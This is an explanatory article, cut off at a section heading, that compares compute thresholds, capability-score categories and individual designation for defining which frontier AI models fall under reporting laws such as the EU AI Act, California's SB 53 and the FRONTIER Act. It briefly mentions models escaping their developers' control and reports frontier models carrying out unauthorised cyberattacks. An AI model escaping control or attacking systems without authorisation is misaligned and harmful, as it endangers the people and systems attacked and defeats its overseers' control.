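# Tiered categories versus per-model thresholds for reporting frontier AI capabilities

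## What a reporting threshold decides

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The same model can write software, work through scientific problems or operate other programs. Which models count as frontier changes fast. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, gave eight examples as of March 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) counted seven in May 2026, none of which were among the earlier eight.

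Developers cannot fully predict what a new frontier model will be able to do, and some of its abilities may stay unknown for a while after it is finished. Lawmakers worry in particular about help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and models that escape their developers' control. Several governments have responded with reporting duties, which require a developer to tell an authority or the public about a model, its risks or incidents involving it. Some have added evaluation duties, which require the developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities or have someone else test it.

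California's frontier law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model and to tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. The largest developers must also publish how they assess catastrophic risk and follow what they published. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds a yearly independent audit from 2028. The EU AI Act requires developers in its upper tier to evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

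These duties can't bind anyone until the law defines which models they cover. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that nobody can enforce or obey a rule about a class of products without a way to tell which products belong to it. "Frontier model" has no self-evident meaning. If a law left the term undefined, cautious companies would do more than it requires and others would break it by accident, while the public paid for the extra enforcement and litigation. New York faced a similar problem. When Governor Hochul signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected in her memorandum to broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The state amended the act in March 2026.

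### Categories and individual designation

A law can specify which models it covers in two ways. It can define a category, which includes every model that fits a general description, whether or not an authority knows of the model. Or it can empower an authority to name particular models, which is called individual designation or listing. Under this approach, the law applies to a model only once the authority has named it.

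The EU AI Act uses both a tiered category and a per-model threshold in the provision that defines its upper tier. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model counts as a systemic-risk model if it has "high impact capabilities", which the act presumes if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), a measure of training compute. A model also counts if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

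The two designs differ most clearly when a developer trains a model past a compute threshold and doesn't tell the authority. Under a category, the law already covers the model and the developer may already be in breach, since the European Commission's *Article 52* allows two weeks for notification. Under pure individual designation, the developer has no obligation yet, because the authority must first learn of the model, examine it and designate it.

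A weakness of categories is that developers do the classifying, at least at first. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York AI rule that let firms decide for themselves whether they were in scope and met widespread "null compliance". Individual designation avoids this by giving the work to the authority, which then needs the staff and access to do it.

A law uses a category if the developer of a model that fits the law's description owes the duties even when the model is missing from any published list. The phrase "per-model threshold" is a poor guide to which design a law uses, since every threshold is applied to one model at a time. A regulator who compares each new model's training compute with a fixed figure is still applying a category, because any regulator with the same records would reach the same answer from the description. A published list of names is also weak evidence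 of the design. The EU act requires the Commission to publish a list of all systemic-risk models, including those that entered through the compute presumption.

Some schemes fall between categories and individual designation. Executive Order 14409, a US order of June 2026, directs officials to set a threshold for cyber capabilities, as a category-based scheme would (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). But the benchmarking process is classified, and a developer finds out whether a model is a "covered frontier model" by asking the government. For the developer, that works much more like individual designation.

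### Criterion, tiers and unit

A reporting rule can be both tiered and per-model. For example, an authority could name models one by one and sort them into four ranks. A category can also be defined by a single cutoff, with no ranks. These designs involve three choices, and a law can make each one separately.

One is the criterion, the thing that decides whether a model is in or out. It may be a compute figure, a test score or an official's judgement. Bommasani and colleagues sort the measurable criteria into four families, each with precedents outside AI:

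- Properties of the developer, such as its number of employees. US workplace-safety rules excuse businesses with at most 10 employees from keeping certain injury logs.
- The cost of building the model, including training compute. The Clean Air Act similarly looks at scale, and requires permits for plants that emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant.
- Properties of the model itself, such as its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities. The comparison here is with laboratory tests for lead in children's products.
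- Impact, such as the number of users. The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra scrutiny on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Judgement does not fit fully into any of the four, because an official can weigh several kinds of evidence together. When the Commission designates a model under the EU act, it considers seven criteria, including the size of the model and its training data, its test results and its number of users.

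A tier is one of several ranked categories, with heavier duties at each higher rank. The EU act has two tiers. Documentation duties apply to all general-purpose models, and testing and incident duties also apply to systemic-risk models. Developers may use more tiers in their own safety frameworks, the documents where they set out which capabilities they regard as dangerous and how they will respond.

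The remaining choice is the unit the law sorts, which may be a model or a developer. The state laws use both. A compute threshold identifies frontier models, and a revenue threshold then identifies the developers who owe the heavier duties. Two identical models can therefore carry different duties if only one of their developers exceeds the revenue threshold.

Bommasani and colleagues are wary of ordinary measures of company size. DeepSeek was a small company when it built a highly influential model, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may all look small by head count. A size rule could also catch a huge firm in another industry that is only experimenting with AI. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should examine the company as a whole, because harm can come from stolen model files, poor internal decisions, or a model that the company uses internally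 and never releases. The two positions are compatible, because Brundage and colleagues first select companies by how capable their AI is and only then examine the whole company. Their threshold moves with the frontier, covering models and systems whose general performance is no more than a year behind the best.

### Ten models, three of them dangerous

In an invented example of what can go wrong, ten models are numbered by training compute, from 1 (the most) to 10 (the least). Models 2, 4 and 8 are dangerous. Model 8 is small, but its developer trained it on specialised biological data. Meeting the law's duties costs $1 million per model.

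| Rule | Models covered | Harmless models covered | Dangerous models missed | Cost to developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High compute line | 1–2 | 1 | 2 | $2 million |
| Middle compute line | 1–5 | 3 | 1 | $5 million |
| Low compute line | 1–8 | 5 | 0 | $8 million |
| Authority names models 2 and 4 | 2 and 4 | 0 | 1 | $2 million |

Over-inclusion is the coverage of models that do not pose the risk the rule is aimed at (third column), and under-inclusion is the failure to cover models that do (fourth column). As long as the criterion stays the same, lowering the line can reduce under-inclusion only by increasing over-inclusion. Compliance burden is the money, staff time and delay that a duty imposes on those who must meet it. It only partly overlaps with over-inclusion, because under the middle line $3 million goes on harmless models and the other $2 million pays for scrutiny that the law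 is meant to require.

Individual designation looks good in the last row because the example assumes the authority judged models 2 and 4 correctly and never looked at model 8. An authority that designated model 3 by mistake, or ran out of staff after model 2, would do worse. The table also leaves out what the authority spends on examinations.

Brundage and colleagues count a dangerous system as a "false negative" if its audit is too weak, as well as if it gets no audit, so a model can fall under a tiered law and still be under-covered. They also note that a rule can burden a small startup by leading it not to launch a product. People differ on which error they would rather accept. California's legislature stated its choice in its findings, which call for "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" but concede that such companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risk and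 need further legislation.

### Why a sharp line misplaces some models

Most real risks come in degrees, unlike the yes-or-no danger in the example, and Bommasani and colleagues begin their argument about scoping from this point. They define a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity, such as training compute, with a value, such as 10^26 FLOP, and applies more scrutiny above the value than below it. The duties therefore increase abruptly at the threshold, even though the risk rises gradually.

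Two models trained with 0.99 × 10^26 and 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP differ in training compute by about 2 percent, and tests of their abilities would probably detect no difference. Yet under a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, only the second model's developer has reporting duties. Moving the threshold only changes which similar models the law treats differently. Even a threshold based on a direct measure of risk would impose different duties on models with nearly equal risk if they fell on either side of it.

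A second kind of error comes from what the law measures. Any usable threshold relies on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the rule is meant to address. Compute is a proxy for capability, and capability is a proxy for risk; *Legal Considerations* warns that definitions with nested proxies are especially likely to drift from their purpose. The middle line missed Model 8 in the example for this reason, and counting its FLOP more precisely would not have changed that.

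These two errors need different fixes. A criterion closer to the actual danger reduces the proxy error but leaves the jump unchanged. More tiers make each jump smaller but create more boundaries for developers and regulators to argue over. Individual designation lets an authority consider more than a single proxy. But the decision is still yes or no, so two similar models can get opposite decisions, and their developers may have no published figure to check them against.

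How much this matters depends on how many models are near the threshold. A threshold that happens to fall in a wide gap between strong and weak models would misclassify few of them. Bommasani and colleagues don't estimate how many models are near the threshold, but their argument is about what thresholds are, so it holds whatever the number.

They advise starting from the purpose of the rule. A law meant to spare startups can reasonably use company size, and a law against misuse should use tests of the relevant capability. They also list three practical considerations. The first is determination time, or how early anyone can know whether the rule applies. A developer can estimate compute before training, but has test results only once the model exists and knows its impact only after release. A law cannot sensibly impose duties about training data on a developer who doesn't learn that the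 law applies until the model is on sale. The second is measurability, which depends partly on whether experts agree on how to measure the quantity. The third is external verifiability, or whether anyone besides the developer can check it. California's law requires a state department to weigh close versions of all three, among other factors, when it recommends changes to the law's definitions each year.

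Bommasani and colleagues therefore conclude that lawmakers should not use compute alone, and that it may work best as an easy first filter for choosing which developers to examine more closely. They find test results and observed impact promising for safety policy, but it is unsettled which tests to trust, and developers of openly downloadable models may not know how people use them. The researchers also argue that whatever metric lawmakers choose, someone must have the power to replace it as well as adjust the threshold.

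The main schemes combine criterion, tiers and unit as follows.

| Scheme | Criterion | Tiers | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High capability, presumed from training compute; or Commission judgement | Two | Model |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Training compute, then revenue | Two | Model, then developer |
| Executive Order 14409 | Classified cyber benchmark and official determination | One | Model |
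| Company frameworks | Capability tests and company judgement | One or several | Model |

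## Categories defined by training compute

The EU act and the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois cover a model if training it takes more than a set number of operations, which is 10^25 in the EU and 10^26 in the three states. The developer calculates the total. In the EU, a developer whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission, which needs some way to check the number.

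### Estimating the operations

During training, a language model reads text and predicts each next token, which is a word or part of a word. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the predictions improve. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), set out the usual way of estimating the work involved. Making the predictions takes about two operations per parameter for every token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out the adjustments takes about four more. That gives:

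training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is therefore 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This is nearly four times the EU figure but 38 percent of the American one. To reach 10^26 FLOP with a model of the same size, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens.

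The formula leaves out some operations, mainly those that relate each token to the others in a passage, which increase with the length of the text. About 5 percent of Llama's training used very long texts. Erben and colleagues compared the short formula with a fuller calculation, which gave 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 percent.

Using the wrong parameter count causes much bigger errors. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for any one token, and only those active parameters belong in the formula. For a model that has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them per token and trains on 15 trillion tokens, the right estimate is 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the EU line. Counting all 600 billion would give 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly put the model far over it.

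A developer can also estimate from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. It is usually between 20 and 60 percent in language model training, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of roughly 10^15 operations per second. If they ran for 67 days at 40 percent utilisation (both illustrative figures), the total would again be about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. At 20 percent it would be 1.9 × 10^25, and at 60 percent 5.7 × 10^25, so any utilisation in the usual range would put this model between the two legal thresholds.

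Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware estimate as the regulator's main measure because it works for any training method and reveals less about a model's design. However, it can't separate two jobs running on the same chips or count work done on another company's machines. They want developers to report both estimates. Earlier research they cite found that the two usually agree to within a factor of two, even when outsiders have to guess some inputs.

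### What goes into the total

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. The arithmetic is easy, but people disagree about which computation to count.

A recital in the EU act (an explanatory passage that guides interpretation) counts the compute used for everything a developer does before release to improve the model's capabilities. This includes pre-training (the long first run on a huge body of text), fine-tuning, and generating synthetic data (text that one model writes to train another). Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, would count only pre-training. They argue that the research linking compute to performance measured pre-training alone, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 percent more compute, and that downstream developers fine-tune models too often for anyone to keep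 re-measuring.

The 1 percent figure is out of date. Erben and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20 percent of the compute for its R1 model on post-training, the work that follows pre-training. Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that such work can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Counting post-training compute would therefore make the total more complete but not a much better guide to what the model can do.

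Erben and colleagues propose counting only the compute that directly changes the released model's parameters. This excludes abandoned experiments and synthetic data generation, though they acknowledge that excluding synthetic data conflicts with the recital. The rule also needs extra provisions for some cases. If a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and joins them into one mixture of experts, the total could be counted as 10^26 or 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component because this is practical and they see no sign of abuse, but they warn that a developer could hide compute this way.

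### When a developer has to notify the EU

Article 52 gives developers two weeks to notify, starting when the model meets the compute condition or when the developer learns that it will. A developer can therefore owe a notification before training has finished, or even begun. Erben and colleagues tried to work out when a developer can be said to know that a model will meet the condition. Companies reveal little about how they plan training runs, so the study relies partly on the economic argument that nobody commits this much money to chips without detailed planning.

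| Stage | Usual timing | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Approximate size of the model, maximum compute available |
| Model design | 1–3 months before | Architecture, rough parameter count, amount of data |
| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Estimates based on smaller test runs |
| Resource commitment | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and committed chips |
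| Start of training | Day 0 | Actual use so far |
| End of training | Usually 2–6 months later | Final total |

They choose resource commitment as the best trigger because the estimate is reliable by then and the developer hasn't yet spent most of the compute. But their timings are inconsistent. In the table, they put this stage at most two weeks before training. In the summary, they say developers typically know one to three weeks before, and they recommend a first notification when compute allocation is final, "typically 3-4 weeks" before. With a two-week deadline, the Commission hears before training begins if the clock starts three weeks ahead, but the run may be twelve days old if the clock starts only two days ahead.

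The study also proposes notification in stages. The developer would send a first notice once it had settled its compute allocation, a fuller submission after training and another when the model was final. The first notice would give the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation, the planned duration and the method behind the estimate. Staging is useful because a regulator can learn early that a large model is coming, before test results are available. It works less well if companies move to continuous training, where they keep updating a model and never commit to it at a single moment. Erben and colleagues would then count the notification period from when a developer commits to a training programme that it expects to cross the compute threshold within a set time.

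The developer may try to rebut the presumption that its model has "high impact capabilities", which the act defines as capabilities matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. It can submit arguments with its notification that the model's particular characteristics make it an exception that poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the upper tier.

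The early deadline makes this harder because a developer that notifies before training has no model to test. Erben and colleagues suggest that the developer could compare the planned design with existing models. That might work for a model that closely resembles an older, well-understood one, but it would be a weak argument for a new design, whose uncertain capabilities are the reason for the duty. The EU AI Act also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary, and Erben and colleagues already favoured raising it to 10^26.

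### Checking the number

A regulator has two things to check: whether a declared figure is right, and whether anyone has failed to declare a model at all.

The easiest way to check declared figures is to compare the developer's two estimates with each other and with its other disclosures, such as energy use. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a breach. Because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, this check is weak near the legal threshold. A developer that used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and reported 0.9 × 10^25 would be off by less than a factor of two. It could also adjust the inputs to both formulas so that the estimates agreed.

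Cloud companies could supply independent evidence of training compute, since they already record how many chips a customer uses and for how long. These records are less useful when the developer owns its data centres or belongs to the same group as the cloud company, and a developer could split a training run between several providers. There is also a legal obstacle because about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would need foreign governments to cooperate or developers to request the records voluntarily.

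To find undeclared training runs, regulators could track large computing clusters and their owners, or require cloud companies to identify their biggest customers, as banks must under anti-money-laundering rules. They could also look for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. Employees could report undeclared runs if the law protected them.

How much this matters depends on how likely developers are to cheat. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (autumn 2024) argues that a company is very unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it when it has a good chance of being caught. This argument is persuasive for a secret training run far above the threshold, but less so for a company slightly above it that resolves every accounting question in its own favour, which may not even be lying.

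### The 10^26 line in the United States

The American figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies to tell the federal government about current or planned work on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, to report how they protected the model files, and to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. The order set a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required companies to report quarterly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finalized the rule.

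In 2024, California Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a compute threshold, and questioned whether a law should look at computation and cost instead of actual risk. A year later he signed SB 53, which also has a compute threshold.

Under SB 53, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning by the same developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

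Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. The report states, among other things, the model's intended uses and any restrictions on its use. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They may not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

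The large developers owe more:

- Their published framework on catastrophic risk binds them, and they must review it every year.
- Their transparency reports must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part.
- They must regularly send the state summaries of the risks they have assessed from using their models internally.

Unlike the EU, California doesn't require a developer to give notice when it crosses 10^26 operations, so the public may first find out from the transparency report, when the model is already being released. The duty to report incidents applies earlier, because a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts the training run.

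Amendments in March 2026 brought New York's RAISE Act close to California's law. Both use thresholds of 10^26 operations of training compute and $500 million in annual revenue, and both impose some duties on all frontier developers but require a framework only from large ones. New York's act has a stricter rule for incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours, and it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. It takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 follows the same pattern and requires yearly audits of large developers.

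Utah's proposed AI law, HB 286, used the same two figures. The White House wrote in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### The federal bills

No federal statute sets a compute category for reporting. The main attempt began in June 2026 with a discussion draft from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), its main duties would have fallen on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which would have had to hire auditors every six months. The draft would also have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models.

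Its safety provisions became a separate bill in July, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill keeps the 10^26 threshold but replaces the single revenue test with two higher tiers, each combining revenue with spending on AI development. The revenue and spending tests cover the previous 36 months and include affiliates. The description of duties below is based on the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

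| Developer | Coverage test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a risk framework; have a yearly audit; register with the Commerce Department; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
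| Very large frontier | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Retain a licensed outside organisation for continuing assessment |

A Commerce Department official would review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. This restriction is odd because the bill also requires the official to consider improvements in algorithms, which let developers build equally capable models with less compute and so are a reason to lower the thresholds.

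A competing draft from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses a different test. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would cover developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. Either condition would be enough, so the draft could cover well-funded laboratories with few customers. For example, it would cover a company that had trained a model above 10^26, spent $2 billion a year on AI research and earned $10 million. The same company would owe only the basic duties under the state laws and under the FRONTIER Act, whose $50 million revenue test it would not meet. If its revenue over three years were $200 million, the FRONTIER Act would treat it as large, but the state laws still would not.

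As of early December 2026, neither chamber has passed the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees on the day it was introduced. In September, Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Trahan has since begun to rewrite the bill. The July version would bar states from imposing new duties in the areas it covers, including those in the three state laws. On 19 November, she released an outline, but not the full text, of a version that would leave more protective state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

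Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January lapses and must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both houses, though AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. For now, American developers need to plan around the state tests.

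### How well compute stands in for risk

Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They still defend using it because regulators need to identify models early and cheaply, and they think the alternatives do this worse. Developers can estimate compute before training, and outsiders can check it without learning trade secrets. Compute also tracks the cost of training, so a threshold mostly spares small developers. A company that cuts its compute to avoid the law will usually end up with a weaker model, which is a fairly good outcome for the regulator. Heim and Koessler would use a compute threshold only as a first filter, to decide who must notify the authorities and test for dangers. The test results would then determine what safeguards a model needs.

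The evidence linking compute to capability is strongest for the average error in predicting text, which falls smoothly as compute rises. Practical abilities improve less regularly. *The role of compute thresholds* gives the example of arithmetic in early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, where scores stayed near zero and then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Erben and colleagues find that compute helps to predict average results over many tasks but is unreliable for any single one. A regulator can therefore use compute to roughly estimate a model's general ability, but not to determine whether it is good at a particular task, such as finding software vulnerabilities.

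Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, thinks even the general link between compute and capability won't last. In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, from spring 2024, he points out that compute is a cost. Some banking rules depend on a bank's size, which banks generally want to increase, whereas AI companies want to use less compute for the same result whether or not there is a law. A threshold gives them one more reason to do so. His examples include a Cohere model that he says beat the original GPT-4 about a year later with roughly one-eighteenth of the parameters.

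He concludes that lawmakers have two bad options. If they keep raising the threshold to match the frontier, the law will cover only the largest companies, which already test their models, while smaller companies soon reach the same capabilities without crossing it. If they leave the threshold at 10^26, the law will eventually cover much of the industry.

*The role of compute thresholds* cites research finding that improvements in algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute about every nine months. At that rate, a capability that first required 10^26 FLOP would require only 10^25 after about two and a half years. A fixed threshold would therefore catch the first model with a dangerous capability but later start to miss others with the same capability.

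Transformer's article aims to catch the first model with a dangerous ability. It discusses dangers that don't exist yet but may appear soon, and predicts that they will appear first in the models trained with the most compute. It argues that governments should test those models and raise the compute threshold if they find nothing dangerous. It deliberately leaves open what to do when the same abilities spread to smaller models, so it answers Ball only in part. His efficiency argument does little to weaken the case for a compute threshold as an early warning, which only has to catch the first dangerous model. But he is right that a fixed threshold will fail if the aim is to keep every model with a dangerous ability under supervision.

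The practical disagreement is also narrower than the two titles suggest. Ball would allow reporting requirements at "frontier compute" levels, and he mainly opposes heavier regulation that a compute threshold triggers automatically. The basic duties in the state laws are close to what he would accept, though the frameworks and audits for large developers are further from it.

Part of Ball's case is out of date. He cited the lack of obvious harm from advanced AI at the time and the serious testing that the largest companies already did on their models. AP now describes frontier models carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. Voluntary testing by some of the largest companies did not prevent these attacks, which weakens his suggestion that a threshold covering only those companies would add little.

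Transformer's best argument for using compute is that a law based directly on dangerous capabilities would require someone to test every new model to find out which ones had them. That would mean thousands of expensive evaluations, mostly of harmless models, and startups would find the cost hardest to bear.

The article is less convincing about reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which improve their answers by doing more computation while in use. Training compute does not include this computation. Transformer suggests counting it as well, or extending the law to any model whose capabilities are similar to those of models above the threshold, though it calls the second idea "a bit of a fudge". Computation in use is awkward to count because it depends on how each customer runs the model, which the developer may not know in advance. The similarity clause has a more basic problem, because applying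 it requires testing models below the threshold, and the compute filter was meant to avoid those tests.

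## Categories defined by capability test scores

A law can also define a category by what a model can do, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. Recent figures from Anthropic strengthen the case for this. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published data showing that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. If so, California's law requires no transparency report for most of those models, though Anthropic is still a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above that threshold.

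*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) is the most detailed plan for using test scores, and appears in the same JRC collection as the compute study by Erben and colleagues. It describes how to decide whether a model has the "high impact capabilities" that put it in the EU act's upper tier. The proposal is outside advice, not the Commission's position. The act defines these capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the method has to rank models and then set a cutoff in the ranking.

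### Turning several tests into one score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that testers score in the same way for every model. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest a basket of six, two of which test agents, meaning models that work through a long task using software tools. Their worked example uses the other four benchmarks and 33 models. The calculation goes like this:

1. The regulator makes a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
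2. It standardises each column by subtracting the average score and dividing by a measure of how widely the scores vary. Otherwise a test with widely scattered results would dominate.
3. It runs a principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of columns on which the models differ most. This combination is the first principal component. Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret it as general capability, since a model that does well on one of these tests usually does well on the others.
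4. It applies the resulting weights to any new model.

For the four benchmarks, with scores written as fractions, the steps reduce to:

score = 2.60 × K + 3.27 × S + 2.30 × M + 1.98 × P − 5.25

Here K (knowledge) is the model's result on MMLU-Pro, S (science) its result on GPQA-diamond, M (mathematics) on MATH-level-5 and P (programming) on HumanEval.

The line is the score of a reference model, here OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 0.99. The table compares it with two invented models.

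| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-4o | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge, with ten answer options per question | 0.735 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| GPQA-diamond | Science questions that can take an expert over 30 minutes | 0.439 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| MATH-level-5 | The hardest level of a mathematics benchmark | 0.476 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| HumanEval | Writing short programs | 0.902 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
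| **Overall score** | | **0.99** | **1.89** | **0.67** |

For Model A the sum is 1.95 + 1.80 + 1.61 + 1.78 − 5.25 = 1.89, so the category covers it. For Model B it is 1.72 + 1.37 + 1.15 + 1.68 − 5.25 = 0.67, which is too low. Model A does no better than GPT-4o at programming but makes up for it in mathematics and science.

Once scores are standardised, the tests have nearly equal weight, each contributing between 23 and 26 percent of the total. A point on GPQA-diamond counts for more in the formula mainly because models' scores on it are closer together. With weights rounded to two decimals, GPT-4o scores 0.98, just under the threshold set by its own performance, so a real rule would need to publish the weights to more digits.

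Hobbhahn and colleagues offer a simpler version that puts every test on a scale from 0 to 1 and averages them. GPT-4o gets 0.64, Model A 0.73 and Model B 0.61, so the verdicts are the same. Across the 33 models, a plain average of the published scores puts the same nine at or above GPT-4o as the full method does. This agreement is a good reason to prefer the average, which a developer can work out on a calculator and a court can follow.

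Neither version specifies which model to use as the reference. Hobbhahn and colleagues picked GPT-4o arbitrarily and thought OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic by July 2025. If the line were at o1-preview's score of 2.79, the category would cover two of the 33 models instead of nine, and Model A would drop out.

The score can also rank a model very differently than compute does. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with nearly four times the EU's compute threshold but scored only 0.52. A regulator applying both tests would presume from its compute that the model belongs in the upper tier, then find from its score that it is less capable than GPT-4o.

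### Screening out weaker models

It would be wasteful to run the full set of tests on models that plainly fall short, especially the agent tests, which cost the most. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose three stages, with percentages that they call illustrative:

1. The developer runs MMLU-Pro. A model that scores below 65 percent needs no further tests, and the regulator does not treat it as having high-impact capabilities.
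2. The developer runs GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, where the minimum scores are 40 and 45 percent.
3. The developer runs the remaining benchmarks and calculates the overall score.

Model B passes both screens, scoring 66 percent on the first test and 42 and 50 percent on the next two. Its developer therefore pays for the full set of tests before learning that the model is below the cutoff.

On the published scores, the first screen would remove 19 of the 33 models, none of which reached GPT-4o's overall score. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave unclear whether the second screen removes a model that fails either of the two tests or only one that fails both. It would remove three more models under the first reading but only one under the second. All three scored below GPT-4o overall anyway, but a law would have to specify which reading applies.

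These tests are fairly cheap. As a guide, Hobbhahn and colleagues consider a benchmark too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days. They suggest using only 50 of the 500 software problems in SWE-Bench Verified. Most developers already run MMLU-Pro. Transformer's objection that capability-based laws would require thousands of expensive evaluations is therefore weaker against this proposal than against a law that requires specialist tests for each danger.

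Scores arrive later than compute estimates, but a regulator could try to predict them. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) evaluates six ways of predicting how well agents will perform. Some predict the score directly from training compute or release date, while others first predict an intermediate measure, such as the first principal component of a model's benchmark results. A forecast like this could give a regulator early notice of a strong model, but it would be a poor basis for imposing duties, because a statistical error could put a developer in breach of the law.

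### Moving the line every six months

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks, the threshold and the testing instructions every six months. At each update, the regulator would place the threshold between the weakest model it counts among the most advanced and the strongest model it doesn't. This relative threshold would move with the frontier, which suits the EU act's definition.

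A model can then leave the category without changing, because newer models have outscored it. As with a rising compute threshold, this works for early warning but not for keeping every dangerous model under supervision, because an older model is as useful to someone building a weapon as it was before the update.

Frontier capabilities can also change a lot in the six months between updates. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they more than triple between updates. A threshold that correctly marked the frontier in January would be far behind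 it by June, and the category would include many models that no longer belong in it.

### How stable the ranking is

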